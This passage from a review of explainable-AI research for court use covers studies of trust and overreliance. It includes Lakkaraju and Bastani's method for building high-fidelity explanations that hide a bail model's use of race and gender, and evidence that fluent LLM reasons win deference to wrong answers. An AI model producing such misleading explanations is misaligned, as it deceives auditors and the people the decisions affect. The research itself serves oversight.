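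## Is the trust that explanations win deserved?

None of the courtroom experiments compared a good system with a bad one, so they can't show whether the trust that explanations gained was deserved. To find out, researchers have to explain a system they know to be bad and see whether people accept it anyway. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) did this with law students and a model for bail decisions.

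### A bail model built to be rejected

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and by law should release only people who are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 facts about each. They asked 47 law students which of these facts a model should use. The students most often excluded race and gender, and most often wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

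The researchers then built the model the students had said they didn't want. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students considered most relevant. The model was a short set of nested if-then rules that anyone could read, and it was a black box only because most of the students never saw them. One rule, for example, rated a Black man who paid no rent as risky. The model classified 83% of the test cases correctly.

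Next, a program generated three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the model's own. The program searched for short rules that matched the model's outputs, and the researchers could bar certain facts from the rules and make it favor others. In the final stage, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, together with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

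| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

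All four groups judged the same model. The 41 students were split into groups of about ten, so 9.1% is one student out of 11, and the gap between 70% and 88% is one or two students. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did little to protect them.

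This is the best direct evidence for the complaint about hidden interpretable models. Students who could read the rules rejected a model that deserved rejection, while most of those who saw a cleaned-up substitute accepted it. But the test was easy, because the model used a fact that the students had already called unacceptable and that appeared by name in the rules. If the model had used postcodes as a stand-in for race, reading the rules might have helped much less.

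### How a perfect match can hide the reason

The misleading explanations had high fidelity because other facts in the records carried much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a tiny example that even perfect fidelity is no safeguard. Each person has two numbers, $x_1$, which the model may use, and $x_2$, which it may not. The model $B$ uses the forbidden number and the explanation $E$ uses the permitted one:

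$$B(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad E(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the data, the two numbers are always equal. The model and the explanation both return 1 for a person with (0.7, 0.7) and 0 for a person with (−1.2, −1.2). The explanation therefore matches every output while giving the wrong reason. Their outputs differ only for an invented person, such as one with (0.7, −0.7), for whom the model returns 0 and the explanation returns 1.

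Real data rarely contain perfect duplicates, so a second theorem covers approximate ones. Let $e$ be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let $r$ be the share on which the best model without the forbidden facts disagrees with the original. Let $a$ be the extra disagreement that comes from also keeping those facts out of an explanation of that substitute model, which should be close to zero. Then there is an explanation without the forbidden facts that disagrees with the original model on at most

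$$e + 2r + a$$

of all cases. If $e$ and $r$ are both 1% and $a$ is zero, someone can produce a respectable-looking explanation with a fidelity of at least 97%. In the bail experiment, leaving out race and gender cost between 0.7 and 1.6 points of fidelity, which no student would have noticed.

Legal texts often contain features that an explanation could cite in place of the ones a program actually uses. Suppose a program predicts that an appeal will fail whenever the file contains the word "interpreter". In the court's past files, the appellants who needed an interpreter were exactly the ones who missed a deadline. The explanation "appeals whose files contain 'out of time' fail" would therefore match every past output. A lawyer would approve of that explanation but be appalled by the real rule. If an appellant who needs an interpreter files on time, the program will still predict failure,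 which is unfair to that appellant and which the explanation does not account for.

LIME would catch this simple case. It compares the outputs for many copies with different words deleted, and here the output changes only when "interpreter" is missing. A word list filtered for terms a lawyer would recognise might not catch it. The Vigo program goes slightly in that direction by putting lawyer-approved terms first, though it isn't meant to mislead. With tens of thousands of overlapping fragments to choose from, it is probably easier to find an innocent-looking substitute in a legal text than among 37 facts about a defendant.

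### True details that mislead

The bail explanations gave the wrong reasons. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but irrelevant information also leads people to support a bad model. Their model predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. The model, which can be written as a decision tree with two questions, predicted that Black men would fail and everybody else would pass.

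The model correctly predicted the results of 93.7% of the 20,000 candidates in the data, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been correct for 94.8%.

The researchers recruited 83 people online and had each of them judge whether eight candidates would pass, while showing them the model's predictions. One group saw the candidate's profile and a line about the university where computer scientists had built the model. Another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The last group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. These profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

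The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more information. Nobody in any group worked out what the model was doing.

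The sample is small, and because the researchers added several panels at once, it is hard to say which one had the negative effect. The differences in ratings of the model's ethics and its treatment of gender could also be due to chance. Still, the result is bad news for suppliers who respond to complaints about opacity by adding a dashboard. These participants would have learned more from two lines stating the model's questions than from all the charts.

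People can spot bias more readily when they see results. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed participants loan applicants, predictions of whether they would repay, and whether they did. Some of the predictions were biased against women. Participants judged identical predictions more harshly when they believed a statistical model, rather than a human analyst, had made them, and the gap widened when the errors were biased. They rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased algorithm. So distrust can be undeserved too, and a court that corrected only for too much trust would leave that distrust in place.

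### Good arguments for wrong answers

A classifier in a court would usually advise a person who makes the decision, so its mistakes matter most when that person accepts them. Researchers call this overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output, or leaving a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate.

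Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, they judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which measures logical reasoning. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 65% of the LSAT questions right, and people working alone in a pilot got 67%. Earlier studies had used AI systems that were much better than their users, so anything that made people follow the AI more often looked like an improvement.

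One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, the researchers adapted short arguments from a preparation book, and where the book had no argument for a wrong option, they wrote one in the same style. So when the AI got an LSAT question wrong, participants who saw explanations read a competent argument for the wrong answer.

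People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain on any task. For beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For example, if explanations raise accuracy by three points on the 65% of questions the AI gets right and lower it by five points on the other 35%, the net gain is 0.2 points.

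Book reviews were the exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. This was possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to ignore the AI.

The researchers also tried giving participants arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

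*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed this experiment by comparing the participants with an ideally rational decision-maker. It confirms that people relied on the AI too much, but finds that this lost them little of the payoff they could have earned. That is somewhat reassuring where errors in both directions are equally bad, but in a criminal court they aren't, and a small average loss could include wrongful imprisonment.

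### Does a visible model help people catch mistakes?

The explanations in Bansal's experiment came from outside the model. A defender of interpretable models would expect better results from showing the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who used a linear model to help estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

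Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight facts about an apartment or just two, its floor area and number of bathrooms. Otherwise, everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

People who saw the two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. They were also worse at correcting its big mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates.

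The researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, to match the rest of the country, and got the same result. They suspected information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights didn't notice the odd apartment. To test this, they added a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and people who saw the weights then did about as well as the others.

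These results are consistent with the bail experiment because the participants had different tasks. The law students had to decide whether to adopt a model, and seeing a forbidden fact in its rules was enough to decide. The apartment estimators had to notice that an acceptable rule gave a silly answer in one case. Reading a model seems to prepare people well for the first task but poorly for the second. The researchers themselves benefited from the model's transparency, since they found its weakness by reading the weights and then designed the odd apartments to expose it.

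A registry clerk who sees a decision path is in the same position as the people who estimated apartment prices. The path "'mortgage' > 1: yes; 'contract' > 1: yes" can be correct and still distract the clerk from the fact that the case is about an eviction. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only linear models and members of the public, and they suggest that decision trees, rule lists or expert users might give different results.

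### What the averages show

Results vary a lot between single experiments, so several researchers have pooled them. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a positive correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

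*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the latest pooled analysis of decision quality, covers 27 articles on classification tasks. People made better decisions with an explained AI than with no AI, but only slightly better decisions than with the same AI without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias from weaknesses in their design or reporting tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

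*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles. It gives effect sizes as the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ.

| Source | Comparison | Material | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Explainability and trust | 90 studies | Correlation 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218) |
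| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI against no AI | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI against AI alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explained AI against AI alone | 7,706 people | Small gain |

If individuals' accuracy has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, an effect of 0.59 is a gain of nearly five points and an effect of 0.07 is a gain of about half a point. Almost all of the benefit comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation.

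Results also vary widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of explanations in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The worst result in their collection came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020). In one of that paper's two experiments, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using AI predictions explained by short decision rules, which is uncomfortably close to how a court might use an interpretable model. The paper concludes only that there is no conclusive evidence of a meaningful benefit from explanations.

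Reviews in medicine give mixed evidence on whether explanations improve doctors' performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies. Many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received the AI's help, so the prediction alone may have produced the gains. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that compared the performance of doctors using AI with and without explanations. Explanations improved results in five, made no difference in six and worsened them in two.

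### When errors are easy to check

Some researchers reply that explanations fail because checking them is rarely worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort against the benefit when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. In its experiments, participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and the researchers varied how hard checking was and how much a correct answer was worth. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was worth the effort.

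This fits Bansal's LSAT results. Checking an argument about a logic puzzle takes about as much thought as solving the puzzle, and only 2% of participants on that task said they had used the explanations to check the AI. A proposed route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall.

A text classifier can come fairly close to this when the relevant fact is written in the document. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 members of the public classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Those who received the AI's prediction with an explanation performed better. Of all these experiments, theirs is the most like filing a judgment, because the reader has the whole text and must choose a category for it. Stuttgart's judges can also consult the text through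 OLGA's links, but a prediction such as "82% likely to fail" gives the reader nothing comparable to check.

An AI can also explain its answer by showing similar past cases, which lawyers might find natural to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared examples with lists of important features. With examples, people were more likely to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one, but also more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. Lawyers might resist this better because they are trained to distinguish precedents, but this would need testing.

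### Reasons written by LLMs

LLMs make good arguments for wrong answers much more common, because they can write a competent case for almost anything. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which readers took GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendation was wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write better, so readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

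Explanations can help if they cite something a reader can look up. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI and could switch between their own answer and the AI's. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence poorly predicted when people switched.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations that reveal an answer's weaknesses. Crowd workers compared pairs of LLM answers and said which they trusted more. In each pair, one answer was based on relevant sources and the other on poor sources or the LLM's memory. The workers then saw the same pair again with truthful notes, for example that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic.

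Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Notes that linked each statement to a source changed the most judgments, moving 27 from the worse answer to the better one.

The gain is large, but the study had only 21 workers, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. The notes were also truthful because the researchers knew which answer was worse, whereas a legal research tool that invents a precedent has no such information unless a separate program looks up the case. That check is feasible for citations, and a "no such case found" message would probably protect a judge better than another paragraph of reasons.

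Even with the notes, workers failed to choose the better answer in 135 comparisons. Several commented that they preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. They also dismissed sources as irrelevant when they considered a question subjective. A litigant reading about the prospects of an appeal might make the same mistake, since many legal questions look like matters of opinion to someone who doesn't know the case law.

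### Deciding first and asking questions

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance on AI into two kinds. Some use explanations or statements of certainty to help people understand how reliable the AI is. Others make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing.

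One of the apartment experiments supports this. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model's predictions, those who were shown its weights were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. This may be because people started from their own estimates rather than the model's. The researchers also changed other parts of the procedure, so the comparison with the earlier experiments is only suggestive.

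A court could apply the same rule to the outcome prediction by hiding it until the judge has read the file and written down a provisional view. The court would then lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save, which would make the tool nearly pointless where speed is the only reason to buy it, as in routing. In sentencing or bail decisions, a second opinion may still be useful after that point.

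Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six law students who hadn't taken part in the main test a program that builds explanations of the model on request. The students could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and see rules organised by race. Only one of the six said they would trust the model, about the same rate as among students who saw the actual rules.

Six people are far too few to give a reliable rate. The students also belonged to the group that had named race and gender as unacceptable in the earlier survey, so they had good reason to ask about both. Someone who doesn't suspect a fault might never ask the question that exposes it. In a dispute, the other side's lawyer has the motive and training to ask, which is an argument for giving that lawyer, as well as the judge, access to the program.

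### Showing the right thing to the right person

The evidence for showing people the model itself depends on who inspects it and when. Specialists who examine a classifier before a court adopts it can read its rules or weights, look for forbidden features and invent test cases, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team did with bathrooms. A judge or litigant could do the same with a two-question decision tree, like the one that predicted bar exam results. They could not do it with a forest of 30,000 fragments, even if the supplier disclosed all of it.

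While the same judge is deciding a case, a warning that the file is unusual might help more. A text classifier could produce one by comparing the document with its training data, for example "this judgment mentions tenants far more often than other judgments in contract law". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose automatic warnings like this, and also hiding a model's details until the user asks for them.

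The warnings in their experiment were always accurate because the researchers had designed the odd apartments themselves. An automatic detector would miss some odd files and flag many ordinary ones. A clerk who has dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss the next warning without opening the file, so a court would need to measure how often the warnings are right before relying on them.
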